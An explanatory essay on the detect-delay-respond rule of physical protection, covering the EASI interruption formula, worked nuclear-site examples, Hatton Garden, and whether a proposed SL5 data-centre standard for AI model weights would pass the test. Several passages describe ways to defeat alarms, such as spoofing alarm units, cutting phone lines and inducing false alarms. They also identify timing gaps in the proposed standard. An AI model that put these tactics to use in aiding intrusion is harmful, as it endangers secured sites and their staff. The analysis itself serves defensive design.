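# Detect, delay, respond: the physical protection rule and the security of AI model weights and data centres

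## What does the rule say, and where does it come from?

A physical protection system is the combination of people, procedures and equipment that protects an asset against theft, sabotage or other deliberate attack. Nuclear sites, banks, art galleries and data centres all have one. Engineers who design these systems for nuclear sites judge them by whether the guards can arrive before an intruder finishes. The intruder needs time to cross the fences, break through the doors and do the work at the target, but the guards start responding only at the first alarm. If they arrive too late, the quality of the fences hardly matters. The same reasoning now applies to the data centres where companies keep AI models, which are worth stealing and, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

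### From weapons convoys to a textbook

The rule comes from Sandia, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory. Sandia had protected weapons for years before anyone worried much about other nuclear sites. Serious concern about those sites began around 1972, according to *Physical Protection*, a short history by Myre and de Montmollin, two Sandia staff. In September 1972, attackers took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics and killed them. Sandia National Laboratories' own chronicle, *1970s*, dates the laboratory's anti-terrorism research and training to that attack.

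Within five years, Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, published a way to estimate on a pocket calculator the chance that guards interrupt a given attack. A report for the US Department of Energy, Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978), then named four functions of a safeguards system: detection, delay, response and deterrence. It set deterrence aside and based its performance measures on the other three. The first measure was the probability of detecting the attacker before the time left in the attack falls below the guards' response time, which is in substance the modern rule. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, wrote that the guards must hear of the attempt "while there is still sufficient time remaining" for them to get there and stop it.

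Most people outside the nuclear world know the method from *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001; second edition 2007), a textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia. The book is close to an official statement of the doctrine. Sandia's own manual for designers of new reactors, *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), refers readers to it for the full treatment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), another US weapons laboratory, still treats detect, delay and respond as the basis of protection design for any asset.

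### Three questions before the first fence

A designer has to decide three things before buying any equipment. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) lists them for Sandia's trainees: what to protect, what to protect it against, and what level of protection is adequate.

The list of what to protect has to be short, because nobody can protect everything. It also has to include what the attacker wants to do with each target. Whitehead and colleagues point out that a saboteur at a power plant only has to get in, whereas a thief has to get in, take the material and get out again. The saboteur's task is therefore usually shorter and harder for the guards to stop.

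Nuclear regulators write a design basis threat, which describes the attacker that a physical protection system must defeat. It covers the class of attacker (outsiders, insiders, or both working together), the attacker's tactics (deceit, force, stealth or a mixture), and the attacker's skills, tools and weapons.

Sandia National Laboratories' training slides, *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), distinguish two kinds of criteria for deciding whether protection is adequate. Feature criteria require particular equipment, such as three sensors on the perimeter, while performance criteria require a result, such as at least a 70% chance of interrupting the attacker. A site with three sensors can meet the feature criterion even if nobody is watching them. Comparing the attacker's time with the responders' time is a performance criterion.

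### Detection, delay and response

Detection requires a sensor to react, a signal to reach a control room, a display to report it, and a person to look and decide whether the alarm is real. If the operator attributes the alarm to a harmless cause, or finds no cause, then on Whitehead and colleagues' definition no detection has taken place, even if an intruder tripped the sensor. Slow assessment also lowers the chance of detection, presumably because the camera may by then show an empty yard. Detection also includes checks on people at the entrance.

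Human watchfulness alone is a weak means of detection. Whitehead and colleagues say that a patrolling guard's chance of noticing an intrusion is typically low. In an interview with Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Garcia cited research that a person can watch up to four monitors for about 20 minutes before losing effectiveness. Garcia uses "detection" to mean a sensor paired with a camera, with the result going to a human operator.

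Delay is whatever makes the attacker's task take longer. Walls, fences and locked doors are passive barriers. Active barriers, such as systems that fill a room with smoke or sticky foam, start working during the attack. The designer measures the delay as the time it takes to get through or round the barriers plus the time it takes to cross the ground between them. Ordinary construction adds very little delay. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer, notes in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that a sledgehammer gets through a cavity brick wall in less than a minute.

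Response consists of interruption, which means alerting the guards and getting them to the right place, and neutralization, which means defeating the attacker once the guards arrive. Aragon calls neutralization very difficult to measure and relies on expert judgement, exercises and simulation to assess it. The timing rule covers only interruption, so it is satisfied if the guards arrive in time, even if they then lose the fight.

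### The rule, stated exactly

The response time must be shorter than the task time that the attacker has left after the first detection. If the first alarm comes at time T₀, the guards interrupt the attack at T_I and the attacker would finish at T_C, then the site needs

T_I − T₀ < T_C − T₀

The left side includes the time spent checking the alarm. The right side leaves out everything the attacker did before T₀.

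In a hypothetical case, a saboteur needs ten minutes: one to cut the fence, one to cross the yard, three to break the building door, one to walk down a corridor, and four to open a vault and wreck what is inside. The guards need six minutes to respond after the first alarm.

| First alarm | Time the saboteur still needs | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, once cut | 9 minutes | 3 minutes early |
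| Building door, once broken | 5 minutes | 1 minute late |
| Vault, at first touch | 4 minutes | 2 minutes late |

The fence is the critical detection point, the last point on the path where detection is still timely. Even the best sensors on the door and the vault would only help the owner establish afterwards what this saboteur had done.

Aragon shows three ways an intruder can finish before the guards arrive, and all three are possible at this site. Detection can come late, if the fence sensor misses the intruder and the first alarm comes from the door. The delay can be too short, if a saboteur uses explosives to cut the work at the vault from four minutes to half a minute and so needs only five and a half minutes after the fence, when the guards need six. Or the response can be slow, if the guards take ten minutes instead of six.

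People often state the rule more loosely, as if one could add detection to delay and compare the total with the guards' speed. Even Sandia's trainers made a mistake in the summary of their 2013 training slides, where they wrote that the total time of detection, delay and response should be less than the adversary task time. Under that version, a thicker wall would make no difference, because it adds the same number of minutes to the delay and to the task time. Using the whole task time is also wrong, because it includes minutes before anyone knew that an attack was under way, when the defender could not yet respond.

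Suppose the owner in the example builds a second wall outside the fence, with no sensor on it, which takes half an hour to breach. The saboteur now needs forty minutes instead of ten, but only nine of them still come after the fence alarm, so the guards are no better off. Whitehead and colleagues accept that such a wall might deter some attackers, but they do not count the delay it adds once an attack has begun. The burglars who robbed a safe deposit company in London's Hatton Garden in 2015 drilled through 20 inches of concrete and left with £14 million in diamonds. Anderson observes of such cases that concrete does not keep out people who can work undisturbed all weekend.

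This is why Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010) recommends detection toward the perimeter and delay near the target. The same slides tell designers to assume that an attacker will work covertly until detected and then switch to open force, so designers should measure delay against an attacker who no longer minds making noise. This layout involves an awkward trade-off, because early detection is most valuable at the perimeter, but Anderson warns that false alarms are also hardest to keep down there.

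### Every path, and more than one layer

All of this has to hold on every path to the target, since the attacker picks the path. Sandia's trainers call this balanced protection. In its strict form, every barrier should take the same minimum time to penetrate and have the same minimum probability of detection. Money spent strengthening the strongest side is mostly wasted. Anderson gives the example of a chip factory with stout walls and a flimsy roof. A terrorist might blow himself up at the main gate to no effect, while a protester who cuts a hole in the roof and drops in burning newspaper could cost the owner hundreds of millions in lost production.

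Defence in depth requires an attacker to defeat several different devices in sequence. Each layer makes the attacker less sure of what lies ahead, requires more preparation and adds a step where the attempt may fail. Variety matters as much as number, because the same method may defeat two identical locks. Sandia's designers also want backup equipment and contingency plans, so that one broken part does not leave the whole site unprotected.

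### Anderson's longer chain, and the quarrel over deterrence

Anderson gives the sequence as deter, detect, alarm, delay, respond. Listing "alarm" separately changes little, since Sandia already counts alarm communication as part of detection, but it draws attention to a step that attackers often target, because a burglar who silences the alarm doesn't need to fool the sensor. Adding "deter" is the more important change, and it restores the function that Sandia's engineers named in 1978 and then left out.

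Garcia thinks little of deterrence, though the interviewer, Purvis, puts the view more strongly ("deterrence has little value") than Garcia does. Garcia calls deterrence "a psychological tool" and says that some attackers are too motivated or too unstable to respond to it. If an attacker sees a camera and robs somebody else down the street instead, that "says nothing about the effectiveness of your security system". Years earlier, in *Overview of Emerging Threats to the United States*, Garcia (1997) granted that deterrence works in politics, but objected that it is difficult to measure and that those who rely on it cannot tell how good their other measures are. A decade without an attack on a nuclear site might mean that the fences deterred attackers, but it might equally mean that nobody wanted to attack.

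Anderson says it depends on who the attacker is. He borrows four example burglars from a US Army expert. Derek is a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell to buy drugs. Charlie is 40, has seven burglary convictions and has learned a lot in prison. Bruno steals art, runs a small gallery as cover and may have help from an unskilled insider such as a cleaner. Abdurrahman leads a dozen agents, most with military training, who have explosives and a state's technical support. His superiors are considering a theft of plutonium.

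Anderson would worry mostly about deterring Derek and Charlie. He assumes that the site will almost certainly detect an attack by Abdurrahman, so the problem is to delay him until the Marines arrive. Bruno is the hard case because few owners have a military budget to keep him out, and each has to work out whether detection, delay or response is the weak point.

Anderson also cites evidence that deterrence can be measured, at least for common crimes. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio tag that lets police find stolen cars. An owner pays about $100 a year for it, and other people gain about $1,500 from the fall in car crime, because thieves cannot tell which cars carry the tag. This also answers Garcia's complaint that a deterred robber just goes down the street, since a hidden device does not push crime next door as a visible one does. But the method only works where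 there are many thefts to count, and a plutonium store has hardly any, so Garcia's objection about measurement still holds there.

Garcia and Anderson therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Garcia's method was developed for assets whose loss even once is intolerable, and against an attacker like Abdurrahman, Anderson relies on delay and response just as Garcia does. Anderson also remarks in passing that the people who design physical defences for banks and computer rooms tend to have Bruno in mind, which is the more useful warning for data centres. RAND's five security levels for AI developers, SL1 to SL5, likewise rank defences by the attacker they can resist, and the top level is meant for attackers far more capable than Bruno.

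### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions of them or more, stored as files. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model without repeating the research and computation that went into training it. Security engineers call the unauthorised removal of such data exfiltration. A rival company that stole the weights would gain a product it did not pay to develop, and a hostile state or criminal group would gain a capable model. Neither the developer nor anyone else could switch off the stolen copy, and the developer could not monitor its use or prevent the thief from training it further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests.

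## How is a site tested against the rule, and what does the test miss?

The earlier example assumed that the saboteur always needed ten minutes and the guards always needed six. At a real site, these times vary, sensors miss people, and messages fail to get through. Engineers therefore estimate the probability of interruption, which is the chance that the guards arrive before the attacker finishes. They can compute it with EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a pocket-calculator method that Bennett published in 1977.

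### The formula

The analyst picks one path to the target and divides it into tasks, such as cutting the fence or crossing the yard. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) lists the inputs. For each task, the analyst enters the average time, its standard deviation (how much the time varies around the average), and the probability that a sensor at the start of the task detects the attacker, which is zero if there is no sensor. The other inputs are the guards' average response time, its standard deviation, and the probability that an alarm reaches them.

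A sensor only helps if the guards hear about it, so the probability of an alarm is the probability of detection times the probability of communication:

P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

The guards then have to get there in time. Sasser treats the attacker's remaining time and the guards' response time as independent and normally distributed, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve. Let μ be the average time the attacker still needs minus the average response time, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. The probability that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm, is roughly

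P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

This equals one half when the two averages are the same, and it climbs towards one as the guards' margin grows. For sensors numbered in the order in which the attacker meets them, the probability of interruption is

P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + (1 − P(A₁))P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂))P(A₃)P(R|A₃) + …

Each term is the chance that all the earlier alarms failed, that this one got through, and that it left the guards enough time.

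### A saboteur with seven tasks

In Sasser's example, an outsider wants to wreck a vital component inside a nuclear facility. The saboteur gets through the perimeter fence (2 minutes), crosses open ground to a point in a camera's view (1 minute), crosses the rest of the yard (1 minute), breaks a locked exterior door (3 minutes), goes down a hallway (0.5 minutes), breaks a locked interior door (3 minutes) and reaches the component (0.1 minutes). The guards need 4.0 minutes on average to respond, and an alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching them.

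The site's probability of interruption is only 0.352, even though the whole attack takes 10.6 minutes, more than twice the response time, and the sensors on both doors work 97% of the time.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance the guards arrive in time | Contribution to P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in the yard (task 3) | 0.3 | 7.6 minutes | almost 1 | 0.27 |
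| Exterior door (task 5) | 0.97 | 3.6 minutes | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Interior door (task 7) | 0.97 | 0.1 minutes | almost 0 | 0 |

The camera is the only sensor that gives timely detection, and it misses the saboteur seven times out of ten. The exterior door sensor goes off only once the door is open, so the guards arrive 24 seconds too late on average. It still helps a little because the guards are sometimes faster than average and the saboteur is sometimes slower.

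The door alarm sounds slightly too late, and this is the easiest problem to fix. If the guards took 3 minutes instead of 4, the alarm would usually be early enough, and the probability of interruption would rise to about 0.88. A barrier that drops across the hallway when the door alarm sounds would have much the same effect. If it lengthened the half-minute walk to between 2 and 2.5 minutes, the probability of interruption would approach 0.9. Improving the camera helps less. Raising its detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 would bring the probability of interruption to 0.751, and detection would have to reach about 0.86 before the probability of interruption passed 0.8.

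A stronger fence adds nothing, like the unwatched outer wall in the earlier example, because no sensor covers tasks 1 and 2 and they therefore do not appear in the formula. But adding a sensor with a detection probability of 0.8 to the existing fence would raise the result to about 0.82.

However, more sensors do not always help. In *Path Analysis* (2011), an exercise for Sandia's trainees, a saboteur carries explosives to a plutonium store. The guards take 146 seconds to respond, and the probability of interruption is 0.54. Cutting the response to 90 seconds raises it to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. The trainees then add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, and the probability stays at 0.99. The changes to response and delay had already moved the critical detection point inward from the yard to the last door. The guards now have time to act even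 on an alarm from that door, so the existing sensors are enough.

### Arriving is not winning

For the effectiveness of the whole system, Sandia's engineers multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

Guards who arrive in time nine times out of ten but win only half their fights protect the target 45% of the time. Sasser assumes that the first guards to arrive can at least delay the attacker until more come. In a 2013 Sandia report, *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, Rivera, Robinson and colleagues note considerable debate about whether the combat simulations behind P(N), the probability that the guards win, are valid.

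### How to steal a painting

The arithmetic is sound, so a clever attacker targets the inputs. Anderson's *Locks and Alarms* describes a series of art gallery thefts by Bruno, a professional thief, several of which would succeed against a gallery with an excellent EASI score.

In one example, the owner has glued a fibre-optic cable to the back of a Picasso that detects a stretch of less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Bruno comes in as a visitor, hides in a broom cupboard until one in the morning, grabs the painting and runs for the fire exit. The alarm works, but Bruno is on a motorbike in under a minute and the police take twelve minutes to arrive. The false input is the delay. Adding up the walls and locks between the street and the painting gives the delay for a burglar who starts outside, but Bruno walked past them during opening hours. With one minute of delay left and a twelve-minute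 response, the probability of interruption is zero even if detection is certain.

Another theft shows how an attacker can make the assumed response time wrong. On a stormy night Bruno sets off the alarm, hides in the bushes and watches the guards find nothing. When he sets it off again half an hour later, they stay inside and he goes in. Anderson treats false alarms as a denial-of-service attack that works by exhausting the people who respond. In electronic warfare, radar operators get worse at their job once more than about 15% of alarms are false, and most people who respond to burglar alarms face a higher rate. After three to five false alarms from the same site in a year, many police forces won't send a car until a keyholder or the alarm company has been to check. The response that the analyst's spreadsheet lists as four minutes then takes an hour or doesn't happen at all.

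EASI has no input for false alarms, so it overstates the benefit of some improvements. Making Sasser's camera more sensitive might well raise its detection probability to 0.8, but if every fox then sets off an alarm, the guards may stop responding. When detection depends on people, the measured rate also varies with how often they are tested. The US Transportation Security Administration hides test guns in luggage to see whether airport screeners notice. According to Anderson, about 20% get through when the agency tests screeners several times a shift, and 60–75% when it tests only once. An exercise with many mock intruders will therefore tend to overstate how well guards would detect a real one at a site where intruders come once in a decade, if ever.

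Bruno can also attack the probability of communication. He phones a rival gallery, pretends to be from its alarm company and asks for the serial number of the alarm controller, which on this model is also the cryptographic key. He buys an identical unit for $200 and splices it into the phone line, where it keeps reporting that all is well. Thieves in Hackensack, New Jersey, used a cruder method in 1981. They cut off a warehouse's alarm, used a homemade device to keep the voltage on the external cable steady so that the security company noticed nothing, and took $1.5 million in jade and gold.

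In the most powerful attack Anderson describes, which needs no electronics, Bruno cuts the gallery's phone line, hides nearby, and counts the police as they arrive and leave. If as many leave as arrived, the custodian has probably decided to deal with the fault in the morning, and Bruno has several hours. Anderson writes that this is more or less the standard way to attack a bank vault, and that criminals have also used it on computer installations. It defeats both the communication and the response, because the police have already come, seen a fault and left.

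Sasser's formula gives too high a result here because it treats each alarm as having its own chance of getting through. That is how the trainees reached 0.99 with a communication probability of only 0.97. This is reasonable if messages fail at random, as when a radio operator mishears one, but a cut line stops every later alarm as well. Rivera and colleagues' restatement of EASI applies the communication probability only once, to the first detection, so the result can never exceed that probability. The two versions barely differ for Sasser's saboteur (0.352 against 0.348), but a site with many good sensors and one phone line should use Rivera's.

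The usual defence is a second, independent means of communication, which London insurers have long required for premises insured for more than £20 million. International Atomic Energy Agency rules go further, requiring sites with more than 500 grams of plutonium to have the alarm centre and an armed response force on the premises.

### Hatton Garden

The Hatton Garden burglars had all weekend to drill, even though they were detected. According to the judge, Kinch (2016), in *Sentencing remarks of HHJ Kinch*, the vault had an intruder alarm linked to a monitoring company, and no staff at night. The gang had keys to the outer doors and seem to have known the door codes. They climbed down a lift shaft into the basement with a drill for the vault wall and equipment to cut the alarm wires.

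The jury heard that the Hatton Garden burglars broke off the alarm's aerial to reduce its range, but that the alarm still alerted the monitoring company once they had opened the iron gates, The Independent reported. The company called the police at 12.21 a.m. on Good Friday, and the police graded the call as needing no response (Allen, 2015, *MPS admits it did not respond to Hatton Garden intruder alarm*). A security guard reached the building at 1.15 a.m. The guard saw no police, found the front doors and fire escape secure, and rang the owner's son, according to the guard's evidence in HuffPost UK's *Hatton Garden Guard Arrived At Site During Heist To Check Safe*.

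EASI counts the arrival of a force able to stop the attacker. The guard was one person checking a locked front door from outside while the thieves were in the basement, so the guard's arrival should not count. Entering it on the worksheet as the response would show the defenders winning easily, because the guard came 54 minutes after the call and the thieves did not leave with the jewellery until Sunday morning, more than two days later.

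The gang failed on the first night. They drilled through the wall, but their pump could not push over the heavy cabinets behind it, so they went home. At a guarded site, that failure would probably have ended the burglary. Here, two of them bought a replacement part in Twickenham, and the gang came back on Saturday night. Somebody had locked the fire escape door they had left open, which frightened off one man. The others ransacked 73 boxes, and nobody discovered the burglary until the security staff returned on Tuesday.

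In a statement quoted by MayorWatch, the police later apologised and admitted that their normal procedures would have sent officers to the scene. It is unclear whether officers would have made a difference. *‘Systems failure’ in Hatton Garden raid* (Allen, 2015) reports Commander Peter Spindler as saying that they would have seen what the guard saw, an eight-floor building that looked secure with no alarm sounding. If so, a faster response would have achieved nothing unless somebody also went downstairs. Whitehead and colleagues would probably say that detection never took place, because the person who checked the alarm found no cause. A better wall or sensor would not have fixed the failure, whether it is classed as one of assessment or of response.

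Anderson writes that the ringleader posed as a phone engineer and jammed the alarm signal at Hatton Garden, but he seems to have mixed up two burglaries. According to BBC News' *Final Hatton Garden raider Michael 'Basil' Seed jailed*, prosecutors made those allegations about a 2010 burglary at a Bond Street jeweller, and the jury cleared Seed of it.

### One path and very little data

Even with honest inputs, EASI has weaknesses long known to its users. It evaluates a single path chosen by the analyst, so it misses any path the analyst overlooks, such as one through a broom cupboard. The answer key to *Path Analysis* says only that the output "may include" the most vulnerable path.

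Sandia responded with software that searches for paths. In its ASSESS and ATLAS programs, the analyst draws a diagram of every layer around the target and every way through each layer. Each program has a library of methods for defeating each barrier (such as a stolen key, a pick, a saw or explosives for a locked door), each with its own time and detection probability. The program then lists the paths on which an intruder is least likely to be interrupted. This largely solves the problem of the forgotten side door, provided the door is on the diagram. But the programs go back to using a single value for every time and probability, rather than a range.

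Those figures are often unreliable. Rivera and colleagues explain that tight budgets often limit testers to six or fewer trials of a task, and many tasks get only one to three. The testers also get faster with practice, whereas a real attacker usually has one attempt. To be safe, analysts choose short times for the attacker and long ones for the guards, so the overall estimate becomes more pessimistic with every step. The result can even depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack into steps. A cautious time for "breach the wall with explosives" may be much longer than the sum of six cautious times for setting the charge, retreating, detonating it and so on, although the attack is the same.

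Rivera and colleagues propose Bayesian statistics instead. The analyst starts with a rough distribution for each task time, based on expert judgement or old data, and updates it with whatever tests exist. They tried this on real test data for seven barriers and 28 tasks. The traditional method gave an average total delay of 3,227 seconds, with a range of 1,614 to 4,841 seconds found by subtracting and adding 50%. The Bayesian median was similar, at 3,453 seconds, but its 95% probability range was 2,295 to 14,311 seconds.

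The difference could decide whether a site passes. Suppose the guards need 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. On the traditional worst case they arrive about three minutes too late, while on the Bayesian figures they almost certainly arrive in time. The Bayesian result might save the owner the cost of another barrier, but I would be cautious about treating it as good news.

 

The traditional 50% cut allowed for a highly skilled team, so dropping it is safe only if the people in the tests were as skilled as the attackers the site has to stop. The long upper end of the Bayesian range mostly reflects how little data there was, so no owner should count on it.

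A smaller problem is that the bell curve has no lower limit, so EASI allows a tiny chance that someone breaks down a door in a negative amount of time. Rivera and colleagues use a lognormal distribution, which cannot fall below zero. The assumption that task times are independent is harder to fix. A skilled team is likely to be quick at every task and a tired one slow at every task, so the total time probably varies more than Sasser's formula implies. Rivera and colleagues discuss ways to adjust for fatigue and stress, but do not use them in their worked case.

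Other researchers use Monte Carlo methods, which simulate the attack many times. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulated attacks on an imaginary nuclear institute for each combination of attacker strategy and insider help, and recalculated the critical detection point for each path. The probability of interruption was 0.86 for attackers who chose their path at random and 0.83 for those who knew the site's weakest path. It fell to 0.73 when an insider disabled both a detection and a delay element on that path. Changing the shape of the distribution for the detection probabilities made little difference, but this does not settle whether the bell curve is good enough for the times.

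They also priced the sensors. One design reached 0.98 for about $19,000. Some designs costing about $28,000 also reached 0.98, but others reached only 0.6. This fits Sasser's example, where a better sensor on the inner door would have wasted money.

Because a simulation explores paths at random, it cannot guarantee that it has found the worst one, so analysts often use a path-search program to find candidates and then simulate those in detail. In principle, a simulation can include rules such as "after the third false alarm, the guards stop coming" or "the guard checks only the front door", but someone must first know that the guards behave this way. The surest way to find out is to set off the alarm unannounced and watch how they respond.

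## Can an AI data centre pass the test?

The published security standards for AI developers don't give enough information to tell whether a data centre would pass. The test compares how long the walls delay an attacker with how long the response takes. The most demanding standard sets a response time in minutes, but its rules for buildings don't specify how long the walls must delay an attacker.

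### RAND's five levels

The levels SL1 to SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, asked about thirty experts which attackers could manage each, and matched a security level to each of five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever a cloud provider's data centre already has |
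| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Guards, authorised entry only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders and planted devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | More guards and electronic surveillance, a log of all access, no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations those states care about most | Many more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices |

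These are feature criteria, and a site can double its guards and still have them arrive too late. But from SL3 upwards, RAND also wants testers to try to break in, which would show whether the guards arrive in time.

Seven of the 38 methods involve physical access. The mildest is to leave an infected USB stick in the car park and hope that somebody plugs it in. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. At the other extreme, the military in Myanmar sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. RAND also warns that physical attacks can be less risky than they look, because a capable group can anonymously hire local criminals to break in. An intruder might need only enough time to plug in a cable with a hidden chip, which sells for $180 and gives an attacker remote control of an ordinary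 computer.

RAND's experts thought that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures, but RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Two years later, SL5 is still a goal. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

### The proposed building

The Task Force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The standard is meant to counter a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so later versions may fill some of the gaps below.

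An intruder would first meet outer layers such as a fence, controls at the building's entrance and a controlled area inside. These layers surround the Red Zone, a hardened enclosure for every system with network access to the protected models. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance has two interlocking doors with sensors to detect anyone following an authorised person through. Only people with the developer's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

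Sensors cover the entry points to the Red Zone, and motion detectors cover the space inside. The response to an alarm must come within 5 minutes for open storage, where secret material sits outside locked containers, and within 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. An AI data centre presumably counts as open storage, because a hall full of servers cannot run inside locked containers.

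### Five minutes against which wall?

For construction, Thiergart and colleagues rely on the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). For walls and vaults, it specifies materials and thicknesses but not delay times. The basic wall is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, chosen for rigidity and soundproofing. Rooms used for open storage without outer layers of security also need steel mesh or plywood in the walls. A vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where concrete is impractical.

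This makes sense for the rules' original purpose, which is to prevent eavesdropping and accidental disclosure and to detect unauthorised entry. An agency that learns of a break-in can at least change its codes and plans, but a developer cannot change the weights that a thief has already copied.

The rules also allow a trade-off that looks doubtful for a data centre. If a site has an outer layer of security, the accrediting official may accept a weaker wall and extend the guards' response time to as much as 15 minutes. That could be reasonable if the outer layer raised the alarm early, but one acceptable layer is a fenced compound with a controlled gate, and the rules do not list a sensor on the fence as part of it. Without a sensor, the site could have a weaker wall and a slower response while gaining very little protection from the outer layer.

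Even a stated delay time would need checking. According to Anderson's *Locks and Alarms*, the typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire department can get through one in two minutes with a modern angle grinder. An attacker with proper explosives can get through almost anything in seconds. Anderson warns that organisations that certify locks and vaults often make outdated assumptions about tools.

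Suppose an intruder sets off a sensor at the fence, takes half a minute to reach the building, one minute to get through a cavity brick wall with a sledgehammer, half a minute to reach the Red Zone and one minute to plant a device or wreck a rack. The attack takes three minutes from the first alarm, plus the time needed to get through the Red Zone's own wall. The one-minute figure for plasterboard is a guess, and probably a generous one.

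| Red Zone wall | Time left after the fence alarm | 5-minute response | 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard, 1 minute | 4 minutes | 1 minute late | 11 minutes late |
| Bank vault against an angle grinder, 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Dead heat | 10 minutes late |
| Bank vault as certified, 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes early | 2 minutes late |

A five-minute response can therefore be excellent or useless, depending on how long the wall delays an attacker, which the draft does not specify. A fifteen-minute response fails in every row.

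The position of the sensors may matter even more. The draft requires them at the Red Zone's entry points and inside it, while the outer layers "may include" fencing and other controls. An intruder who cuts through the wall between two doors might not be detected until the motion detector inside reacts. The intruder would then need only one more minute, and the guards would arrive four minutes too late, however strong the wall was. The standard would need to require reliable sensors at the fence and on the outside of the Red Zone wall. It would also need to require a delay, measured by trying to break in, that exceeds the response time by a margin.

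### Who comes when the alarm sounds?

US regulations require nuclear power plants to keep armed responders on site. The draft's rules for buildings set a deadline for the response but do not specify who must respond. The responders could be the company's own guards, a contractor or the local police, and the choice affects how fast they arrive and what they can do.

Police have the legal powers, but they may be far away and may have stopped answering a site's alarms after several false ones. Private guards can be on the premises, but in the United States they generally have little more power than an ordinary citizen to detain or shoot anyone, though this varies by state. Many data centres would presumably use guards to check the alarm and police to deal with the intruders. In that case the calculation should use the police's response time, unless the guards can hold the attackers off until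 the police arrive.

RAND's example of an armed break-in shows what happens when guards can't stop an attack. The attackers entered a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. Because the guard was already on the premises, an assessment based only on arrival times might have rated the response as instant. But the guard failed to neutralize the attackers, who were criminals after ordinary hardware. Trained agents sent by a state to steal a leading model's weights would be much harder to stop.

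An armed force like those at nuclear sites would help, but a company probably could not create one without new legal powers or government guards. It would also be expensive, and most attempts to steal weights will probably come over a network, where armed guards cannot stop them. The case for such a force is strongest at the few sites where developers intend to claim SL5.

### Who certifies the building?

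In the government system, a site security manager carries out the rules and an accrediting official approves the result. The official reviews the design, decides whether a substitute for a standard measure is good enough, and can accept a weaker wall and a slower response. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns officials that manufacturers' claims to have built to the standard may be inaccurate.

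Thiergart and colleagues give the official's job to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager. The person who runs the building could then also approve it, while working for a company that wants it open. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

Self-certification is practical because a company's officer knows the site and can act quickly, and the Task Force wants developers to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. It is also fairly harmless for something like the thickness of a wall, which an outsider can measure later. But a company can write "five minutes" for its response time on a form without anyone having tested it. An independent team that set off the alarm unannounced and timed the guards would remove much of the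 doubt, even if the government never accredited the building.

### People who start inside

An insider with a valid pass walks through every layer of security without setting off an alarm. If the insider is first detected at the rack and needs only one minute there, a five-minute response is too slow.

The two-person rule is the main physical safeguard against insiders. It relies on each employee to detect misuse by the other and, because so little time is left, to stop it as well. This works only if the second person understands what the first is doing and is willing to interfere. The draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, which is stronger because one person cannot complete the operation alone, however much time they have.

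Both measures fail if the two people act together, whether willingly or under duress. In December 2004, the Provisional IRA kidnapped two keyholders of the Northern Bank in Belfast, held their families at gunpoint and forced the keyholders to let the robbers into the bank's headquarters the next day. The robbers took £26.4 million. Anderson, who used to work in banking, recalls telling cash centre managers that dual controls were there to stop criminals taking their families hostage. The controls offer that protection only if the attacker believes one hostage is not enough and cannot take two. RAND's SL5 therefore includes protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material.

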